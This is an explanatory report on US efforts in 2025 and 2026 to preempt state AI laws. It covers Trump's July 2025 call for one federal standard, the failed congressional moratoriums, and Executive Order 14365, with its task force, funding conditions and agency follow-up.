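# Trump's July 2025 call for one federal AI standard that supersedes state laws

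## What Trump said on July 23, 2025, and what his Action Plan said

On July 23, 2025, US President Donald Trump called for a single federal standard for artificial intelligence that would override state AI laws. He was speaking at the "Winning the AI Race" summit in Washington on the day the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. "We need one common sense federal standard that supersedes all states, supersedes everybody," he said, "so you don't end up in litigation with 43 states at one time." He did not explain the number 43. The quotation is from Rev's full transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*. Shorter versions stop at "all states" and omit his reason for the standard, which was to keep AI companies out of court.

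Trump was speaking to the industry when he said "you." *Trump reveals 'AI Action Plan' shaped by tech lobbyists* (O'Brien, Swenson and Binkley, 2025) names the hosts as the Hill and Valley Forum, a bipartisan group, and the "All-In" podcast, a business and technology show whose four presenters included Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. The official record, *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (Office of the Federal Register, 2025), shows that he began speaking at 5:21 p.m. in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium. From the stage he greeted Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir. He also greeted Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate had voted down 99 to 1 three weeks earlier.

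After the speech, Trump signed three executive orders on data center permits, AI exports, and ideological bias in AI that the government buys. None of them dealt with state AI laws, and his call for one standard had no legal force of its own.

### Bills and laws in the states

The United States had no general AI statute when Trump spoke. It still had none in March 2026, when Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* described federal policy statements not backed by any significant federal legislation. Congress had passed one narrow law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of notice.

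State legislatures were much busier. The figure that circulated in the debate was more than 1,000, which Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) also reported two weeks before the speech. It counted bills, and most state bills never become law. The tracking service MultiState.ai, in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws for the whole year. Of those laws, 67 restricted deepfakes and only 28 put mandates on private companies, most of them limited to one industry or use. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, defined an "AI law" slightly differently and counted 121 laws in 39 states by July 1, 2025, and 159 by the end of the year.

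The narrowest count is probably the most useful for judging Trump's complaint. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) leaves out criminal-law updates, task forces, bills that mention AI only in passing, and similar measures. It counts 210 bills in 42 states that could affect companies building or using AI. By October 2025, governors had signed eleven of the bills that directly affect the private sector, and nine more were awaiting their decision.

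When Trump spoke of "50 different sets of state laws," he was forecasting more than describing. The forecast was plausible, since MultiState.ai had counted 99 new laws in 2024 and the total was climbing. But the broadest state law, Colorado's 2024 act on "high-risk" AI systems, never took effect. Colorado's legislature delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a lighter law focused on notices to consumers.

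### What it takes to override a state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so judges apply it when it conflicts with state law. How much state law is displaced depends mostly on what Congress writes. Under floor preemption, federal law sets the minimum that companies must do, and states may require more. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states have a higher one. Ceiling preemption limits what anyone may require of companies to what federal law requires, so states can't enforce stricter rules.

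Trump was asking for a federal standard that states could not exceed. A federal minimum would still let California impose stricter rules, and he was complaining about states that do that.

A moratorium, the kind of measure the Senate had just rejected, bans states from making or enforcing AI rules for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. A standard has to set out what companies must do, but in the speech Trump named no duty that it would impose, no agency to enforce it and no bill. That narrows the difference between the two ideas, because a standard that overrides state laws but requires very little of companies would work much like a moratorium that never expires.

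A president cannot supersede state laws by announcing a federal standard. The Constitution gives supremacy over state law to itself, treaties and federal laws, and Congress makes those laws. A federal agency can sometimes displace state law with a regulation, but only under power Congress gave it. An executive order can tell federal officials to sue a state or review its grants, but it cannot repeal the state's statute. If the administration sues, a court decides whether the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. In E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI*, Pat Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law and Graduate School, said of Trump's later executive order of December 2025, "There is no federal law that categorically preempts the states in this arena."

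### The strictest-state argument

Trump wanted a federal ceiling on AI regulation because AI companies sell across the whole country. If a company operates under 50 sets of laws, he said, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules", because the company has to build its product to satisfy that state. One governor who dislikes the industry could then hold it up everywhere, even if the other 49 states want it to go ahead. Trump therefore called for a federal rule to "supplant the states".

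He told the audience that somebody had warned him, just before he went on stage, that this was an unpopular thing to say. A few minutes later he said, "We want to have rules, but they have to be smart," and near the end of the speech he spoke of "sensible, smart regulation".

The argument works best for duties that apply to the AI model itself. A developer (the company that builds the system) trains a model once, at great expense, and sells the same model in every state. If a big state requires a safety assessment before release, the developer cannot do the assessment for that state's residents only. People on both sides of the preemption debate agree on this mechanism. In the magazine Reason, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, predicted that any comprehensive AI regulation California passes will probably become the national standard in practice because of the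 size of its market and the number of AI companies based there. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* similarly states that many developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

But later events give some reason to doubt the conclusion Trump drew. California and New York enacted safety laws for frontier developers in 2025, and Illinois legislators passed one in 2026. According to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement provisions, though Illinois also requires outside audits. The strict states set the terms, as Trump had predicted, but the industry did not come to a halt. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, welcomed the result in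 *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as a "de facto national standard through reverse federalism".

The argument is much weaker for rules about how someone uses AI in a particular place. Suppose a state makes employers tell job applicants that software will screen them. An employer can add the notice to its forms in that state and change nothing elsewhere. Similarly, a 2025 Illinois law, HB 1806, allows licensed therapists to use AI only for defined support tasks, but it does not bind a therapist in Texas. Rules like these are common, and they mostly fall on the deployer, meaning the company or agency that uses an AI system on people. By Gluck and colleagues' count, about 42 percent of the 2025 bills with obligations for industry targeted a use or a context, while 29 percent targeted a type of technology.

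The two kinds of rule can overlap. The Illinois law also forbids anyone to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional, and Gluck and colleagues think this may push developers to build guardrails into general-purpose models. The state law would then affect products used across the country.

Trump's first complaint also contains a second one. If the strictest state's rules really prevail, a company in effect has one demanding set of rules to follow. Having to follow many different sets is another problem, and it falls hardest on small firms. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), which argues on behalf of startups, contends that a startup with customers in twelve states may have to comply with twelve rulebooks, and that the inconsistency hurts more than any single rule. This "patchwork" argument, to use the critics' word for differing state rules, covers the local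 uses that the strictest-state argument misses. It supports making the rules uniform but does not by itself show that they should be light.

Trump's worry about a hostile governor also applies to Washington. A hostile federal government could hold up the industry in all 50 states at once, while a governor can be a problem for companies that want to do business in one state and usually needs a legislature's help. Trump seems to have noticed this, since he added that "hopefully" the right person would be in office. He also extended his argument to Europe and Asia, saying that companies would otherwise have to cater to the toughest country. Congress cannot displace the European Union's AI Act, so a developer that sells worldwide would still have to satisfy a strict foreign regulator.

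Straight after the line about 43 states, Trump said, "You got to go litigation-free." A uniform federal rule would not achieve that. People harmed by an AI product can sue under state consumer-protection or product-liability laws that never mention AI, and a federal AI standard would not stop those suits unless Congress wrote it to bar them. Copyright law, which Trump had discussed a minute earlier, is already federal and the same in every state, yet The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI under it at the time. To end litigation, Congress would also have to limit liability, which is a separate and much larger request than replacing state AI rules.

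Trump offered one precedent, saying that he had "just terminated" California's car emission rules, which had required action by Congress. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but California can do so when the federal Environmental Protection Agency grants it a waiver. In the spring of 2025 Congress passed three resolutions cancelling such waivers, one for cars and two for trucks, and Trump signed them on June 12. California and other states sued to challenge this method. Congress was removing an exception to an existing federal ban on state standards, whereas no federal statute imposed a comparable ban on state AI laws in July 2025.

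### The Action Plan's narrower approach

Trump made the call for one standard in his speech, not in the plan released that day. Readers could easily take it to be part of the plan, because news reports put the quotation directly after their account of the plan's measures on state laws. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains no equivalent statement in its 23 pages, and no request that Congress preempt state law. It does refer to "national standards for AI systems", in a passage about the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, working with industry in areas such as healthcare and farming. Those are technical standards, with no suggestion that they would replace state statutes.

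The Action Plan says AI is too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. Federal AI funding should therefore not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". The same sentence adds that the federal government should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The White House did not define "burdensome" or "prudent", or name any state as an example of either.

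The plan recommends two actions on this basis. First, the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, would work with agencies that run discretionary AI-related funding programs. Those agencies would "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" and limit funding where a state's rules might make it less effective, "consistent with applicable law". Second, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, would evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The first action would put pressure on states through grants, but neither would strike down a state law. The plan may differ from the speech partly because its stated aim was to list recommendations "that this Administration can deliver", and an administration cannot deliver a superseding standard alone.

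In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, published the same day, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote that the plan "wisely rejects the maximalist position" of the failed moratorium. He doubted that either tool would do much. He found it hard to identify any significant AI-related federal funding that states were receiving, so there would be little to withhold, and he thought the FCC's authority over telecommunications services was unlikely to support any broad preemption of state AI laws.

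Critics objected to the plan as a whole. The day before, more than 100 groups, including labor unions, parent groups and privacy advocates, had signed a resolution against letting industry drive AI policy. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog that signed the resolution, called the plan a "sellout." He said it gave technology giants "sweetheart deals" while ordinary people paid higher electricity bills.

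Spokane Public Radio's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025) reported that the AI developer Anthropic shared the administration's worry about a burdensome patchwork of state laws. But Anthropic still opposed stopping states from protecting their citizens against powerful AI "if the federal government fails to act".

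## Two failed attempts in Congress in 2025

Two months before Trump's speech, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The ban was part of the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed the House on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Its main clause, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, House drafters added an exception for criminal penalties shortly before the vote. The bill contained no federal AI rules to replace the state rules it would have suspended.

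Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it, MeriTalk reported. She called the ban "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the ban still included.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Supporters put the ban on enforcing state AI laws in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about spending or revenue out of reconciliation bills, and the ban was not mainly about either. The House had placed it beside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems. Weil (2025) wrote in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s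 AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that it "strains credulity" to call a decade of preemption a necessary condition of that spending.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on a grant. His June 5 version added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal program for internet access. To get a share of the new money, a state would have to pause its AI rules for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who interprets the chamber's rules, decided on June 21 that this condition satisfied the Byrd Rule, as Reason (2025) reported. She confirmed her decision on June 27, after Cruz revised the text.

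The rewrite started a second argument over how much money was at stake. Cruz's office said the condition applied only to the new $500 million and that a state could avoid it by not applying for that money. A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text held the whole $42.45 billion "hostage".

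Cantwell's staff explained why in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The federal government had already committed BEAD money to the states, but the states had not yet committed any to the internet providers who would build the networks. The new condition applied to money under "this section", which the staff read as covering the entire BEAD statute. They gave the example of Utah, which had $317 million coming and a law requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. On the staff's reading, Utah could not pass that money on to providers until it certified that it was not enforcing the law, even if it never asked for any of the new money.

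In a June 26 memo, Arnold and Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that courts would most likely accept this reading, though this was not certain.

The last version of the text, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), was narrower on this point. Its pause covered only the new $500 million, but another clause let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to any state that accepted new money and then broke the pause. Under this version, Cruz was right that a state could decline the money, but Cantwell was right that a state that accepted it risked much more than its share of the $500 million. Cantwell also argued that states would not really be free to decline, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to approve every state's spending plan and she thought he could refuse until the state took the new funds. Cruz's office replied that she was "still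 wrong", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

### Who wanted it and who did not

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the measure was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company would comply with 50 sets of rules. Lutnick posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", close to what Trump would ask for in July, but the bill contained no such standard.

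Much of Trump's own party joined the opposition. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary, Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, objected in defense of states' right to make their own laws. Forty state attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and two think tanks, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, also objected.

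Other opponents worried more about particular harms. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a letter from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shared the concern about children and also spoke for Nashville's musicians. The moratorium threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

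### The last two days

On the evening of Sunday, June 29, Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep enforcing rules that, in her words, "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

The exemptions in the text were weaker than that description. They covered "generally applicable" laws, and the amendment gave as examples laws on child online safety, deceptive business practices and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Those laws were exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A statute written specifically for chatbots is arguably not generally applicable, so the pause might have applied to the laws that worried parents were asking for.

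Cantwell's office published a long list of laws at risk, including a 1981 Arkansas law against automated telemarketing calls, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. The Arkansas law treats machine dialing differently from human dialing, so it might also fail the test. The office went too far in saying that states and parents would have to prove that a law placed no undue burden on a company. The amendment did not say who had the burden of proof, an omission that would itself have produced lawsuits. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* paraphrases a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, about "reams of litigation" and a new kind of patchwork.

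Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, about a day after announcing it. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and she joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision.

The Senate took up the moratorium shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during an all-night session of votes on the budget bill. (The official record dates this June 30, when the session began.) Cruz called up the compromise and said Trump had told him the night before that it was "a terrific agreement". He blamed its collapse on "outside interests", including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors. He then withdrew it. Saying that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", he suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each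 senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. By 4:24 a.m., the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025).

### How to read 99 to 1

The vote count became the standard shorthand for opposition to preemption, but it overstates how lopsided the contest was. Cruz voted to delete the measure he had championed. He had just withdrawn the compromise, so a senator who favored a pause gained nothing by voting for the older, harsher text. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, but he opposed the budget bill as a whole, so his vote is hard to read as loyalty to the White House.

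Andrews reports that four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had openly opposed the provision from the start. All 47 senators who sit with the Democrats voted to delete it. By a rough count, the moratorium would have lost 51 to 49 if those four had joined them and every other Republican had backed it. If Blackburn had sided with Cruz, the vote would have been tied 50 to 50 and the amendment to delete the moratorium would have failed. The moratorium could well have survived under the deal, but Cruz's claim that the deal would have "passed easily" looks generous unless it would also have won over some of the other three Republicans.

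The vote is also weak evidence of how many senators would oppose any national standard. The text before them suspended state laws and offered no federal protection in return, and the amendment's two sponsors both said they wanted federal legislation. Cantwell said the result would let senators work on "a new federal framework". Blackburn went further and accepted preemption in principle, but she wanted federal protections first. She said in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that Congress could not block the states until it "passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law.

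The vote shows that almost no senator would publicly support a bare moratorium once the deal had failed. Some House Republicans still supported preemption in general. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee where the ban began, told reporters, "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end", according to Inside Privacy. Trump signed the budget bill on July 4 without the moratorium.

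### The defense bill

The second attempt came in November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on November 17 that Republican leaders were considering preemption language for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so lawmakers often try to attach unrelated measures to it. The Byrd Rule does not apply to the NDAA, so Republicans no longer had to tie preemption to broadband grants, but the bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

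Trump backed the plan the next day on Truth Social. He wrote that "We MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, or China would "easily catch us in the AI race". He asked Congress to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". He also accused some states of trying to build diversity ideology into AI models, and said a federal standard could be written "in a way that protects children AND prevents censorship", as quoted in Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws*.

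In July, Trump had argued for the standard mainly from the industry's point of view. His November post also promised to protect children. This made sense because concern about child safety was a major reason the moratorium failed, and Blackburn and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri were still pressing the issue. But Trump again did not say what the standard would require or who would enforce it. Without those details, the promise could not meet Blackburn's condition that federal protections be in place before state protections are removed.

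Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was not persuaded either. Earlier that day, he had called preemption a "subsidy to Big Tech". According to Fox News, he said it would stop states from acting against "predatory applications that target children" and against online censorship of political speech. Trump was presenting a federal standard as the solution to both problems.

Sacks and Scalise led the effort in Congress, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for a preemptive federal standard. The most important resistance probably came from members of the armed services committees in both chambers, who were negotiating the defense bill. On December 2 Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights", but that "both sides are kind of dug in". Later that day Scalise told reporters that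 the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, though leaders were "still looking at other places". A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025) quoted both men. Hawley responded, "Good. This is a terrible provision and should remain OUT", according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips.

It is hard to say exactly what Hawley and the others defeated. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) wrote two days later that it was not clear what the text would have been. Bloomberg described several proposals in circulation, some of which would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. Those would have been closer to Trump's request than the summer's moratorium was, at least in form. Congress never voted on any of them, so the episode does not show how many members would have supported a federal standard, narrow or broad.

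Negotiators released the defense bill on Sunday, December 7, without an AI preemption provision. StateScoop reported that early the next morning, Trump announced he would sign an executive order on state AI laws that week.

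## The executive order of December 2025 and what came of it

The White House had drafted an executive order on state AI laws before Congress dropped preemption from the defense bill. The draft leaked in November, and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, accused the White House of trying to "shield big corporations" from even basic safety duties. For a few weeks it looked as if Trump might not sign it. On December 8, the morning after negotiators released the defense bill, he wrote on Truth Social that there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI. He signed the order three days later.

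Trump said in the Oval Office that companies "can't go to 50 different sources" and that "you have to have a central source of approval when they need approval," as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Trump signs order seeking to limit state-level AI regulation*. Executive Order 14365, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instructed his officials to sue states, list the state laws they found "onerous", hold back grant money, look for ways to preempt state laws with existing federal powers, and write a proposal for Congress. The order did not create a central source of approval.

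Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, compared the signed order with the leaked draft and found them virtually identical in substance, though the White House had softened the opening. The draft attacked two state laws by name, Colorado's 2024 act and California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety protocols. It also dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The signed order dropped that phrase and named only Colorado's law. Bullock thought this made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53.

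### What the order did to state laws

The order did not void or suspend any state law, though many readers probably got the opposite impression from the news. The day after the signing, Mike Masnick collected headlines from The New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and The Guardian in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), and summed them up as reports that Trump had "blocked states from passing AI laws". The ABA Journal ran a Bloomberg story under a more careful headline, which described the order as "seeking to limit" state regulation.

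Trump acknowledged in the order that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until then, he wrote, his officials would "check the most onerous and excessive laws" coming from the states. Companies still had to obey state AI laws already in effect when he signed the order. In the spring of 2026, the law firm Proskauer (2026) was advising employers to keep complying with state and local AI laws.

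The order's exemptions also caused confusion. Section 8(b) lists child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and states' own purchase and use of AI as subjects where lawful state rules should remain in force, but it limits only what Trump's advisers may recommend to Congress. The order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

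The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. This promise depends on how officials use their discretion. Bullock doubted that they could keep it as a blanket policy, because "child safety" is a loose category and legislators could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes to fit it.

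### The task force

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the administration's policy. (A Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes a later group with a different job, coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

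The task force needs a legal ground for each suit, because a state law is not illegal merely for conflicting with a president's policy. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also includes a catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful".

The commerce argument is more ambitious. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant commerce clause. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement that growers pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona. Under that case's test, a law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local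 benefits. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that state AI safety laws could fail this test because they burden companies nationwide and are unlikely to make residents much safer.

Bullock thinks this argument would probably lose in court. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favor in-state businesses over outsiders. Even supporters of the commerce argument usually admit that the AI laws they object to don't do that. Courts also tend to let legislatures decide whether a safety law is worth its cost. A state law that exempted the state's own AI companies would be much easier to overturn.

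Masnick pointed out that a win based on a broad reading of the dormant commerce clause could also bring down state laws on age verification and social media moderation, many of which Republican legislatures passed.

The problem with the second ground is that there was little federal AI regulation for state laws to conflict with. Bullock added that companies could already sue on this ground without the department's help. In December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state AI laws.

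### The missing list of "onerous" laws

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish its evaluation of state AI laws. Trump wanted it to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

Some websites reported that the department had met the deadline. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* named the laws supposedly on the list: Colorado's act, California's SB 53 and its law on disclosing training data, and New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) reported the same news on March 19.

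The reports were wrong. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* found that the evaluation was one of three steps due on March 11 that agencies had not completed or publicly announced. Proskauer could not find a published evaluation either. The wiki's report of the evaluation was probably easier to believe because the four laws it listed were the ones most people would have guessed. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* made a similar mistake, reporting that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued its policy statement on March 11. The FTC did not publish even a proposal until July.

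There is no sign that Commerce has published the list since. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that publishing it would not invalidate any law, because that would take a lawsuit and a court order. But the delay matters because two of the order's other tools depend on the list. The broadband condition applies to states whose laws are on it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does not have to act until 90 days after Commerce publishes it.

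### The broadband money

The second overdue step concerned BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in the summer. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, had withdrawn approval for states to spend BEAD money on anything except building networks, which left roughly $21 billion in non-deployment funds. Trump told Commerce to issue a notice making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for those funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

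The order's funding threat was broader than the last version of Cruz's plan, which put BEAD money at risk only if a state accepted part of a new $500 million. Under the order, a state could lose money just because Commerce objected to its AI law. Bullock thought the funding section was the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, since the threat could work even if no court upheld it. He expected it to work best on Republican-led states, which have more reason to avoid a fight with Trump. Small rural states also need the money more than California or New York do.

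It is unclear whether the administration could legally withhold the funds. Congress set the formula for dividing BEAD money and did not mention AI laws. In a similar case in November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department for requiring grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The court found that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. But states may find a BEAD case harder to win, because Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the usual law on agency procedure. In suits brought under the BEAD statute, a court can overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct.

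There is no rule yet on whether a state's AI laws affect its share of the $21 billion. On September 3, 2026, NTIA announced that some of the money would go to homes and businesses that still had no service. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) mentions no AI condition in its account of the notice. A spokesperson said that guidance on other uses would follow once NTIA knew more about the cost of this round. The steps in the notice could take up to 277 days, or until June 2027. One outside estimate put the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave more than half of the $21 billion for other uses.

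Even specialist coverage has blurred the difference between what the order directed and what has taken effect. In November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) wrote that the order "made" states with onerous laws ineligible. Trump had told Commerce to make them ineligible, but Commerce had not published the list identifying those states.

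Trump also ordered agencies to consider whether they could make other grants conditional on states promising not to enforce disfavored AI laws while receiving the money. He set no deadline for this review. Bullock put discretionary grants to state and local governments at more than a quarter of roughly $1 trillion a year, but he expected that agencies could not attach this condition to most of them.

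### The FCC and the FTC

Trump asked the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of all the tools given to agencies, this comes closest to what he had called for in July, because it would put a federal rule in place of state ones. FCC chairman Brendan Carr told Congress, "We're going to initiate a proceeding," and said that the agency was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. He does not appear to have opened one, and without the Commerce list he is not late. (Proskauer gives March 11 as his deadline, which misreads the order.)

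In September 2025, the FCC had already asked about preempting state AI laws in a separate proceeding on barriers to building wired networks. California's attorney general and 23 others objected in December, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a civil liberties group, also objected, arguing that Congress had given the FCC no power to preempt state AI rules.

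Some supporters of preemption agree with EPIC on the law. Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock calls a staunch supporter, concluded that stretching the Communications Act to cover state AI laws would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The FTC got further. On July 1, 2026, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, nearly four months after the final version was due. The FTC based its argument on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It reasoned that consumers expect AI systems to be accurate and objective because companies market them that way, so a company that secretly steers its system's answers toward some other goal deceives consumers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC (2026) therefore argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

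This argument has a gap, because the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by clearly disclosing what its system is designed to do (Inside Privacy, 2026). If so, a company could adjust its system to satisfy Colorado, tell its users, and comply with both laws. The conflict that is supposed to displace the state law would then disappear, unless that law forbade the disclosure.

EPIC raised a more basic objection in comments filed on July 31, the day the comment period closed, writing that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." Its president, Alan Butler, had made the same point about Trump in December, writing that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC's claim about the FTC is probably too sweeping if it means that federal consumer protection rules can never displace a state law. But Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used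 its ban on deceptive practices to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law, and a policy statement generally cannot preempt anything by itself. The statement's practical use would be in court, where a company fighting a state law could cite it. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed.

### Colorado changes its law before a ruling

Colorado was the obvious first target. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers of certain AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", and to keep extensive records of their efforts. Trump claimed in the order that the act "may even force AI models to produce false results". Bullock considers the act "a pretty bad law" but thought Trump's claim was wrong. The act covered only treatment or effects that were already "unlawful", and it did not require false output.

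xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department brought its own challenge, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The statute gave that argument something to work with. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination left out systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A lawyer could argue that Colorado was punishing some unequal treatment while permitting treatment it favored.

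Trump spelled out two grounds in the order, and equal protection is not one of them. Even a clear win on equal protection would therefore not have tested the commerce argument or the FTC's theory about deception.

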